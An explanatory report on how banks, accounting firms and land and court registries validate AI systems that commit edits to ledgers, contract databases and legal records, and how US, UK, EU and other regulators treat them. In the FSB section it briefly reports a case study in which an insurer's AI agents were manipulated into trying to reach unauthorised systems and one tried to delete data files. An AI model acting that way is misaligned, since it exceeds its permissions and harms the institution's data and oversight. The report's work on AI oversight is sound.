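# Independent validation of AI systems that edit shared financial and legal records

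## How AI systems edit shared records, and who checks them

Independent validation is the testing of a system's soundness, performance and limits by people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. Banks have long done this for the statistical models they use to price loans and forecast losses. Over 2025 and 2026, banks, accounting firms and corporate finance departments have begun to use software to change the records themselves. An AI editor is an AI system that can add, change or delete entries in a record that many people rely on, such as a ledger, a loan file or a contract database. Many AI editors use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can therefore work from an email or a scanned contract, where older software needed a form with the fields already filled in. But free text often has two reasonable readings, and an AI editor that picks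 the wrong one produces an entry that looks as orderly as a correct one.

### Shared records and systems of record

A shared record is one that several people or systems read and act on. For example, accountants prepare a company's financial statements from its general ledger, which holds all the company's accounts. A court docket lists the filings in a case, and lawyers calculate their deadlines from the dates in it. Buyers use a land register to find out who owns a house and who has lent against it.

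The same fact is usually recorded in several places. A loan's interest rate may appear in the signed contract, a contract database, the billing software and a spreadsheet. The system of record is the database whose entry counts as authoritative when the copies differ.

A wrong figure does more harm in a ledger than in a draft, because people read a draft to find mistakes and don't read a ledger that way. If a loan's new interest rate is entered wrongly, billing software issues an invoice at that rate, the borrower pays it, the finance team reports the income, and a manager relies on the report when deciding how much more to lend. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the invoice and the report need correcting as well as the entry, and it may be too late to change the lending decision. Mistakes in public registers are even harder to undo, because strangers use the registers. A lender who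 searched the register last week and lent money based on the result has no reason to search again.

Santiago Nestares, co-founder of the accounting software company DualEntry, says in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* that "finance doesn't run on drafts; it runs on validated records." Nestares sells software with validation built in, and newer models have overtaken the ones DualEntry tested, but his point doesn't depend on the models' scores. Errors in books also carry forward, because each month's accounts start from the last month's closing balances. In summer 2025 Penrose Labs built AccountingBench to test this kind of work, using a year of financial data from a real software company. GMA CPA, describing the test for accounting clients, warns that small errors in closing a company's books can compound over time.

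### Systems that propose and systems that commit

Some AI editors only propose changes, and the record stays as it was until a person accepts them. Others commit changes, meaning they edit the record themselves, and people may or may not review the edits afterwards. This difference matters more than how sophisticated the system is. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, introduced a framework for examiners in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US government's new term for AI. The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

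Most accounting products that propose changes work similarly, with staff reviewing what the software suggests. SAP's *Automate journal entry preparation for manual accruals* describes an agent for accruals, the entries that a company makes for costs it has incurred but not yet paid. The agent calculates the amounts from past data and the company's accounting policies, then gives the accountant a filled-in list of journal entries to review and confirm. Microsoft has a preview version of an agent for account reconciliation, which means comparing two records that should agree and explaining every difference. Where a voucher amount doesn't match, the agent may recommend a new journal entry. The user can accept it, reverse the transaction, link the transaction to another or leave it unchanged. Workday's *Reconcile AI Matches Individually*, a manual page updated in May 2026, describes how staff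 review and accept the matches that the software suggests for lines on a bank statement.

The best-described case at a large bank is BNY, which holds $59.4 trillion in assets for other institutions. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported in October 2025 that BNY was giving bundles of AI agents their own login IDs and email accounts. Microsoft's case study *The making of a frontier firm*, which the payments news site PYMNTS dates to May 2026 in *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), reports nearly 140 of these digital employees, each with a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. BNY's first digital employee for payments has one task. It reads the address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country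 code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft, which supplies BNY with software, reports that validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%, but it does not report how often the corrections are wrong.

Goldman Sachs also plans to use Anthropic's Claude in trade accounting, alongside rules-based systems and human oversight, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. By July 2026, major US banks were assigning AI agents jobs in their operations, Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

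AI systems also edit contract databases. OpenAI's finance team used to read each signed customer contract line by line and retype the start date, billing terms and renewal clauses into a spreadsheet. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Shows Off Contract Review Agent* (2025) reports that the team's workload grew from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in less than six months, with only one new hire. The team's agent now turns the documents into tables in the company's data warehouse and flags non-standard terms, with reasons and references, for experts to review. OpenAI reports that this has halved review time and that the agent has processed thousands of contracts.

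Among the systems that commit edits, the largest published numbers come from Xero, which makes accounting software for small businesses. Its Auto Bank Reconciliation matches lines on a bank statement to entries in the customer's books, and completes high-confidence matches without user confirmation. Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) reports that it had done so for more than 100 million transactions by August 2026, while still in beta. Some matches are based on a rule the customer wrote or an invoice already in the books, and others are predicted from how other Xero customers handled similar transactions.

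Xero says that the feature reconciles over 60% of the transactions it receives, with about 96% accuracy. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of automatically reconciled lines that users did not correct, averaged over April to July 2026. A wrong line that nobody noticed therefore counts as accurate, so true accuracy could be well below 96%. It could be higher only if users changed lines that were already right. If the same rate held across all 100 million transactions, users would have corrected about four million of them, and the number of errors they missed is unknown.

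Rival products also save changes to the books. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* explains that QuickBooks posts some transactions automatically and marks them with badges so that users can find them later. The agent from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, does more. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ramp Unveils Accounting Agent to Streamline Bookkeeping* reports that it creates and posts accruals at month end and, under rules that the customer sets, approves routine, low-risk spending and sends it to the accounting system.

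Vendors stress that users can reverse these edits, which offers real but limited protection. Undoing a match restores the entry but does not correct any invoice or tax return that went out in the meantime.

The distinction between proposing an edit and committing it also weakens when reviewers accept edits without reading them. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and studied task data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting tools. Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*. A click on "accept" is therefore weak evidence that anybody checked the output. The same study also found benefits, including monthly statements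 7.5 days sooner and more detailed ledgers, so firms have good reasons to keep using the tools.

### One edit from document to ledger

Either design suits loan servicing (the billing and bookkeeping after a bank makes a loan) and docketing (entering court filings and deadlines in a calendar). Both tasks depend heavily on dates. The following example is invented.

A US bank has lent $2,000,000 at 6.0% a year. The bank and the borrower agree to raise the rate to 6.5%, and the bank's AI editor, which has permission to commit changes, processes the amendment.

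1. The source document arrives. It is a PDF from counsel in London, who wrote the effective date as 03/01/2026, meaning 3 January.
2. The editor extracts the facts it needs: which loan, what rate, from when. It gets the loan and the rate right. It reads the date in the American order, as 1 March.
3. It turns those facts into a proposed change, which is to replace 6.0% with 6.5% from 1 March 2026.
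4. Software checks the proposal. The loan exists, the rate is within the permitted range and 1 March is a real date, so the change passes. A reviewer in New York who opened the PDF would see 03/01/2026 and quite possibly make the same mistake.
5. The editor commits the change to the contract database. It also adds a line to the audit trail, the time-stamped log showing who or what changed an entry, from what, to what, and on what evidence. The log is a faithful account of a wrong edit.
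6. The editor copies the change to the servicing system, the ledger and a public lien filing, which is the notice on a public register of the bank's claim on the borrower's collateral.

| Record | Content after the edit | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract database | 6.5% from 1 March | Lawyers and loan officers looking up the terms |
| Servicing system | Bills at 6.0% through 28 February | The borrower, who pays the bills |
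| General ledger | Interest income at 6.0% through 28 February | Accountants preparing the bank's statements |
| Public lien filing | Amendment effective 1 March | Other lenders and anyone buying the loan |

From 3 January through 28 February is 57 days. The bank should have charged an extra half a percentage point for each of them, so the understated interest is

2,000,000 × 0.005 × 57/365 = $1,562,

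or about $27 a day. (A contract that counts a 360-day year, as many commercial loans do, would make it $1,583.) From 1 March the rate is correct and so is every later bill. The shortfall stops growing, and nothing in the spring's invoices would make anyone look back at January. For a $2,000,000 loan the sum is trivial. A thousand amendments like this one would cost the bank about $1.56 million, and an AI editor that misreads one British date will probably misread the next.

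The error has the same form as BNY's "York". Both readings are legitimate, and the text in the field doesn't show which one the writer meant. A date is ambiguous in this way when the day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower, which is true of 132 dates a year. The American reading of 13 January would fail because there is no thirteenth month, and the software would have to stop or try the other order. Resolving 03/01 requires information from outside the field, either from the law firm's London address or from a phone call to the person who drafted the amendment.

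Step 6 is getting faster. In *AccountAgent* (2026), Huang, Yu and colleagues describe a design in which a confirmed sales order produces a ledger entry immediately, where older systems would wait for a nightly run. This keeps the books more current but removes the hours in which someone might have caught a bad entry. SAP, Europe's largest vendor in this field, has set out a direction in which more than 200 specialised agents respond to business events. SAP researchers Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee simulated agents at that scale in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), and argue that such autonomy needs permission limits, validation logic and predictable fallbacks. Their test system checks the structure of a plan before running it, since a malformed plan would otherwise fail partway through. A loan edit that failed partway would leave records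 that disagree. The edit with the date error runs to completion, so all four records agree and reconciliation finds nothing.

### Builders, validators and auditors

The builder is the vendor or in-house team that makes the AI editor. Builders test their own systems, often thoroughly, but they also choose the test documents and define success, and they want the product to ship. In the loan example, a builder who tested on a thousand American amendments could honestly report excellent results on dates.

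A reviewer, such as the BNY manager who approves a corrected payment, checks one edit at a time, while a validator finds out how the system behaves in general and where it fails. For the loan editor, the validator would ask what documents the bank receives, learn that some come from London, and test the system on those. Validation also requires what bank supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical review by experts with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. A second AI model can help, but if it also reads dates month-first, it will approve the same mistake.

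Internal auditors work for the institution but outside the department that runs the system, and they usually report to a committee of the board. They check whether the validation took place, whether anyone fixed the problems it found, and whether the editor has gained any permissions since it was approved. External auditors come from an outside accounting firm and give an opinion on whether the financial statements are free of material error, meaning error large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. An error of $1,562 is far below that threshold at any sizable bank. An external auditor might come across the loan in a sample, but the bank doesn't hire the auditor to look for errors that small.

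The OCC treats several of these jobs separately. Its sixteen-component framework has one entry for testing, another for documentation and auditability, and a third for internal audit and independent challenge. Accountants have long insisted that the person who records a transaction should not also approve it, and Huang and colleagues build that rule into their system's access controls. Products now on the market make this separation somewhat harder to maintain. A person who certifies an account traditionally vouches for someone else's work, but Workday's *Accounting Agent* offers agents that help to "prepare, reconcile and certify accounts" while accountants set the rules and handle exceptions. Workday lists its financial-close component as coming soon.

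BNY has a more extensive review process than most. Microsoft describes sixteen steps of review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations between an idea and a working agent. Even there, human reviewers kept sending back some of the payments agent's responses. Microsoft says the responses weren't wrong and the reviewers had habits left over from the old way of working, which the team addressed through coaching, recalibration and retraining. That may well be right, but old habits and system errors can both produce a high rejection rate, and the team that runs the system has an obvious interest in which explanation is accepted. Someone with no stake in the answer would need to compare a sample of the rejected responses with the source documents.

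A small business that turns on automatic reconciliation relies on its owner, perhaps an outside accountant, and the accuracy figure on the vendor's website, because it has no validator or internal auditor.

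## What financial regulators require of validation

US bank supervisors have published guidance on checking models since 2011, and the biggest banks have whole departments to follow it. But in April 2026 the supervisors rewrote the guidance and left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks by itself. Most AI systems that edit records are generative or agentic, so the best-developed practice of independent validation in finance does not formally apply to them.

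### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the original guidance in April 2011, under the Federal Reserve number SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. Banks had entered the 2008 financial crisis with models that underestimated how closely losses would move together. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* partly blames the damage on a lack of independent challenge.

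Under SR 11-7, validators were generally expected to be independent of a model's builders and users, and banks were expected to review each model at least once a year. SR 11-7 was officially guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a handbook for examiners and a 1997 guide to credit-scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no annual cycle for validation, and the timing depends on what a model is for and how often it changes.

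The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory.

Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. The agencies did not write them for AI editors, but the loan amendment with the British date shows how each part would apply to one.

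The first is conceptual soundness. The validator examines the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests the developers ran. For the loan editor, this means finding out how it chooses between day-first and month-first dates, and whether it uses the sender's address. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models.

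Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what actually happened. A model that predicts loan defaults can be checked this way because within a few years the borrower has either paid or not. Ledger entries are harder to check because no later event reveals, for example, that a loan's interest rate should have risen on 3 January, and a borrower who paid too little has no reason to complain. Someone has to work out the right entry from the contract by hand, which costs enough that a bank will only do it for a sample.

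The third part, ongoing monitoring, checks whether performance holds up as products, clients, data and markets change. For example, when a bank takes on its first London borrowers, the editor's inputs change even if the software doesn't.

The agencies also kept the idea of effective challenge. In 2011 they tied it to incentives, competence and influence, and in 2026 to expertise, independence and standing. But they now add that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. This is partly right, since a separate department can approve models without scrutiny and a capable colleague of the developers can review them thoroughly. But an examiner can check an organisation chart in an afternoon, while judging rigour means redoing some of the work. The new wording will therefore suit a bank that wants a validator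 who won't object. The agencies still list the conflicting incentives of developers and validators as something for banks to manage.

SR 26-2 also covers aggregate risk, which builds up across a bank's models when they depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods. Ten models could pass validation individually and still all fail on the same day for the same reason. This passage is the most relevant to AI editors, because an editor and the second AI that checks it may come from the same vendor or have learned to read dates from much the same text. The agencies don't specify how to measure this overlap.

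### What footnote 3 leaves out

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

This produces some odd results. Suppose a bank could use any of four tools to enter the new interest rate and its start date:

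| Tool | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet formula that reads dates month-first | Outside, as simple arithmetic |
| A script with a fixed month-first rule | Outside, as rule-based software |
| A statistical classifier that scores each possible reading | Probably inside, as non-generative AI with a numerical output |
| A language model that reads the PDF and commits the change | Outside, under footnote 3 |

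All four could write 1 March, and the borrower's bill would be the same. Deleting the footnote might not bring the language model into scope either, because its output is a date copied from a contract, and a bank could reasonably argue that this isn't a quantitative estimate.

Tools that are out of scope can also feed models that are in scope. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), points out that auditors already follow data from generative AI tools through a bank's credit models and into its reserves for expected loan losses. Those credit models are in scope, and testing them includes checking the quality of their input data. So a validator might eventually reach the AI editor, but would start from its output, such as a column of interest rates that all look plausible.

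The guidance is not binding, even for models within its scope. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on such practices and on the formal notices that examiners send to banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Errors in records would have trouble meeting a high threshold for criticism, since a thousand misdated amendments, at $1.56 million, come to about 0.005% of the assets of a $30 billion bank.

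Footnote 3 leaves banks to choose controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. In April the OCC added that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), dated 9 July, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

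### The OCC's framework for examiners

By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The OCC's framework for national banks followed on 4 November. It concentrates on what SR 26-2 leaves out and refers examiners to the April guidance for other kinds of AI.

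The OCC's main suggestion is that uses where failure would have greater consequences may warrant tighter limits on what a system can do alone, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. To classify a use, a bank may look at the consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act it has given the system. Under this approach, the four tools in the table would rank by what they can do to the loan record.

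Reversibility is another factor in the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. An AI editor's rating depends on which of its actions the bank considers. The loan editor first changes a database field, which anyone with access can change back in seconds. Its last action amends a public filing that other lenders may already have read. A bank that considered only the database change would conclude that the editor needed very little checking.

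The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. BNY's payments agent works this way.
- Human-on-the-loop means that a person actively monitors the system, with the authority and the practical ability to step in.

An editor that commits its own changes can have only the second kind of oversight, and "practical ability" is a fairly demanding standard. If an editor makes 5,000 changes overnight and a supervisor first opens the log at nine, the supervisor can repair any damage but could not have prevented it. The OCC used AI to help draft the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text, so the drafting process had a human in the loop under the OCC's own definition.

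The framework's model risk component lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to features of the use such as its potential consequences, how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how far it relies on vendors who update their models continuously. Morrison Foerster lists these features without saying whether each should lead to more checking or less. A model that a vendor changes every month arguably needs more independent testing than a stable one, but a bank could also cite the monthly changes as the reason full validation is impractical.

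Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that cause material harm, such as a misread amendment from London.

The OCC's supervisory framework imposes no duties on banks. Its verbs are nearly all "may" and "could", and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank's lawyers will still read the framework, since it contains the questions an examiner is likely to ask.

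### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

Regulators elsewhere have mostly kept generative AI within the scope of their rules. Bank supervisors include the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in the UK, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) in Canada, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. The EU's AI Act covers every industry.

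| Text | Force | Generative AI | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Non-binding, since April 2026 | Excluded | Objective experts with "sufficient independence" |
| US: OCC framework | For examiners only, since November 2026 | Main subject | More independent validation where consequences are higher |
| UK: PRA statement SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations, since May 2024 | Not excluded | Independent validators |
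| Canada: OSFI guideline E-23 | Supervisory guideline, from May 2027 | Included | Independent reviewers |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Included, with AI agents | Checks in proportion to risk |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary, final version October 2026 | Included | Left to the institution |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, in stages | Included if the use is high-risk | For finance and court uses, the provider itself |

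Under Britain's SS1/23, unlike the American text, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a system that turns a contract into database fields can readily count as a model. Independent validation is one of the statement's five principles, and each firm must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. But SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which leaves out most small banks.

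OSFI's Guideline E-23 in Canada is broader, covering insurers as well as banks and including AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Institutions have until 1 May 2027 to comply. MAS proposed its guidelines after reviewing how banks in Singapore managed AI. In December 2024, it reported that banks were already having higher-risk AI independently validated or reviewed before use. Much of that was older, predictive AI, so the finding is only modest evidence that the same can be done for language models.

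In June 2026, the FSB published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes the practices as a menu. According to the draft, banks are adopting AI quickly in operational work such as document automation but remain cautious about using it for core financial decisions. AI editors belong to the operational work. Commenters ranged from the American Bankers Association to the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks, but urged the FSB to stick to principles and not let the practices and case studies become prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026).

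The final version of the FSB's sound practices came out on 15 October with twelve practices and more material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside vendors, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices include testing and monitoring AI systems regularly and keeping human supervision in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This case study is probably the most useful part of the document for anyone considering giving an agent write access to a ledger. The law firm Skadden, writing about the June draft in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), predicted that the practices would influence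 supervisors although they are not binding.

The AI Act is binding, but its high-risk list also leaves out most AI editors. In finance, the list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. In the courts, it covers systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in arbitration and mediation. It excludes purely administrative work in support of the courts, which seems to include entering filings on a docket. Company ledgers, contract databases and land registers are not on the list.

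For the uses on the list, the Act requires risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. But the builder of an AI system for credit scoring or judicial use may certify its own compliance without an outside body. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

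### The argument over the US exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion of generative AI from the US guidance ten days after it appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that a new technology may need a different approach. She expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover generative and agentic AI in the meantime, and worries that supervisory guidance could keep smaller banks from using new tools. She also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the sound practices, which cover generative AI, so she has overseen both texts.

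American Banker's June opinion piece goes further and calls traditional validation before use "nearly impossible" for these tools, because vendors update them continuously and employees use them in ways nobody planned. A bank that spends a year validating a defensive tool may also be less safe than one that deploys it immediately, since attackers don't validate their tools before using them.

This argument is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant on every employee's laptop, but much less so for an AI editor, which does one job on one kind of document. The right answer is usually in that document or near it. A bank can collect 500 old amendments, have lawyers write down the correct entries, and run the editor on the amendments before launch and after every vendor update. The new guidance would also have left room for urgent needs, since SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model in such cases before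 validation is complete if it limits the use or monitors it more closely. Most complaints about rigid rules are about the 2011 text, which the agencies were replacing anyway.

Critics of the exclusion don't generally want SR 11-7 back. The American Banker piece on unanswered questions accepts that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment, but objects to removing it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When agents work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, it may be hard to tell whose error caused a wrong entry. The piece cites a Deloitte finding that nearly three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% have a mature way of governing them.

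*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that some state attorneys general share the concern and want Congress to reverse the direction the federal agencies took this year. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework appeared six weeks later and answers part of the criticism, but only for national banks and only as a guide for examiners.

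Banks have their own reasons to validate AI systems. American Banker reports that vendors typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees. Insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard business liability policies. If an AI system corrupts a bank's ledger, the bank will therefore pay for most of the damage itself.

This incentive works best when the bank itself loses money. In the loan example, the bank lost $1,562 and might eventually notice. If the amendment had lowered the rate, the same misreading would have overcharged the borrower for 57 days and made the bank's books look slightly better than they should. A lender who relied on the wrong date in the public filing would be in an even worse position, because it would have no contract with the bank and could not see the bank's controls. Bowman has said that the Federal Reserve is giving priority to matters that lead to a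 bank's failure, which errors of this kind will almost never cause.

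## Validation of AI edits to legal records

People who lose money through a mistake in the land register for England and Wales can usually claim compensation from the state, even if they have no contract with whoever made the mistake. The state pays because entries in the register have legal force. Someone wrongly named as the owner of land owns it in law until someone corrects the entry, and may be able to sell or mortgage it before then. By contrast, a wrong interest rate in a bank's ledger doesn't change the rate the borrower owes under the contract.

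For most business records, a validator can treat the source document as correct, and the institution can fix any entry that differs from it. But an error in a legal record may be impossible to fix a year later. Somebody may have bought a house or missed a deadline because of it, and a correction could take property from a person who did nothing wrong.

| Record | Effect of an entry | Who can correct it | Who usually bears the loss |
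|---|---|---|---|
| Land register, England and Wales | Can make someone the legal owner | The registrar or a court | The registrar, by paying an indemnity |
| Consolidated statute | Often none, but readers take it to be the law | The publisher's editors | The reader |
| Contract database | None, since the signed contract prevails | The company that keeps it | The company or its counterparty |
| US federal court docket | Can start the time limit for an appeal | The court | The litigant |

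### Land registers

The *Land Registration Act 2002* governs the register for England and Wales. Section 58 gives a registered owner legal ownership even if the transfer behind the registration was forged. Schedule 4 allows a court to order a change to correct a mistake or bring the register up to date, and allows the registrar to make such changes without a court order.

A correction that harms a registered owner's title counts as rectification, which has stricter rules. Suppose an AI editor misreads an old deed and registers a garage to the Smiths when it belongs to the Patels. If the Smiths are in possession of the garage, nobody can take it off their title without their consent unless the Smiths caused or substantially contributed to the mistake by fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust for some other reason to leave the entry alone.

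Whichever family loses the garage can claim an indemnity from the registrar under Schedule 8 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*. Claimants get nothing if their own fraud contributed to the loss, and less if their carelessness did. If the Smiths keep the garage, the Patels' indemnity cannot exceed its value when the mistake was made. If it was worth £10,000 when the mistake was made in 2026 and £18,000 when the Patels found out in 2036, the limit is £10,000, plus any interest and costs. A mistake can therefore cost its victim far more if it goes unnoticed for ten years than if it is found within a week.

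The courts have read the indemnity generously. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), a lender had registered a mortgage over a house in 2006, unaware that an unknown fraudster had forged it. The registry deleted the mortgage, and the registrar argued that the deletion was not a rectification and that the lender had no claim. The Court of Appeal dismissed the registrar's appeal, Estates Gazette reports, so the registry, rather than the innocent lender, bore the loss.

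Software already makes some changes to this register without a caseworker. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the removal of a deceased owner's name as an example of a fully automated application. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) adds the severance of joint tenancies, which stops a co-owner's share from passing automatically to the survivor. Residential mortgages are due to follow in 2026/27, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes “step-change in automation” with digital remortgage*. HM Land Registry calls all this automation, not AI. Its headline indicators don't include an accuracy rate for automated updates. The indicator for the quality of new entries shows an 11.7% improvement but not the underlying error rate.

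HM Land Registry uses a large language model to build a separate national register of local land charges, which are obligations such as tree preservation orders and planning conditions. The model works with character-recognition software to turn councils' old records into structured entries. According to HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026), one person runs the tool and a data quality and assurance team cross-checks the results. In the London borough of Newham, the job took four people four weeks, compared with an estimate of 20 people for three months.

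Every batch from Newham passed its quality assessment first time, and by March 2026 the tool had had no quality or completeness failures. That is encouraging, but HM Land Registry's post doesn't give an error rate, the number of entries the assurance team checks, or the number of mistakes a batch can contain and still pass. That team is separate from the data scientists who built the tool, though both work for the registry. If the tool missed a tree preservation order, the order would still bind whoever bought the house, and the buyer would have to seek compensation under the Local Land Charges Act 1975.

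HM Land Registry paid £2.44 million on 775 indemnity claims in 2025–26, about 0.5% of its fee income. Eighty claims for errors or omissions in register entries made up 37% of the amount paid, and five claims for fraud and forgery made up another 38%. An organisation that pays for its own mistakes has a better reason to validate its software than a vendor whose contract caps its liability. But indemnity payments are a poor measure of accuracy, because they cover only mistakes that someone noticed and lost money over, often years after the entry was made.

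### Statutes and contract databases

When Parliament amends an Act, it usually passes a list of instructions such as "for 'ten' substitute 'twelve'". Editors apply these instructions to the older Act to produce a consolidated text, which is the version most lawyers read. On the UK government's legislation website, the page for Schedule 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* carries a warning that revised legislation "may not be fully up to date". If the editors make a mistake, the Acts Parliament passed are still the law.

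Such mistakes can last for decades. In 1916 the US Congress allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance. From 1952 the compilers of the United States Code left the provision out, believing that Congress had repealed it in 1918. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never repealed it, and traced the confusion to misplaced quotation marks in the 1916 Act. A bank that had stayed out of the insurance business because it relied on the Code could not claim compensation from anyone.

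There are few public accounts of AI doing this work, and no well-known accuracy figures. The UK site credits its updates to an editorial team and gives no error rate alongside the text. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to suggest changes to its laws, which is a different job from recording changes a legislature has already made. An AI editor for consolidated statutes could also make the same kind of error as in the loan example, copying an amendment perfectly but applying it from the wrong date.

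Contract databases have even less legal force, since the signed contract governs. A court can sometimes correct a contract that fails to record what the parties agreed, but no court needs to correct a company's database. The company can still lose money by relying on a wrong entry. If its database shows a renewal deadline a month late, the contract may renew for another year before anyone gives notice. The published results for OpenAI's contract agent cover speed and volume, not accuracy.

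### Court dockets

A party to a US federal civil case usually has 30 days to appeal after the clerk enters the judgment on the docket. Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court correct a clerical mistake in its records on its own initiative, but the correction may not help someone who relied on the mistake. In *Bowles v. Russell*, a judge gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed on day 16, and the Supreme Court held in 2007, five to four, that this was too late. Judges are immune from claims for damages over such mistakes, and court clerks often are too.

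Some clerks' offices now let software update the docket. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024) describes a chain of five software robots in a Texas county:

1. The first watches the queue for new filings and locks them for review.
2. The second downloads each document and works out what kind it is.
3. The third compares the details that the filer typed in with those in the document.
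4. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing.
5. The fifth updates the docket in the clerk's own system.

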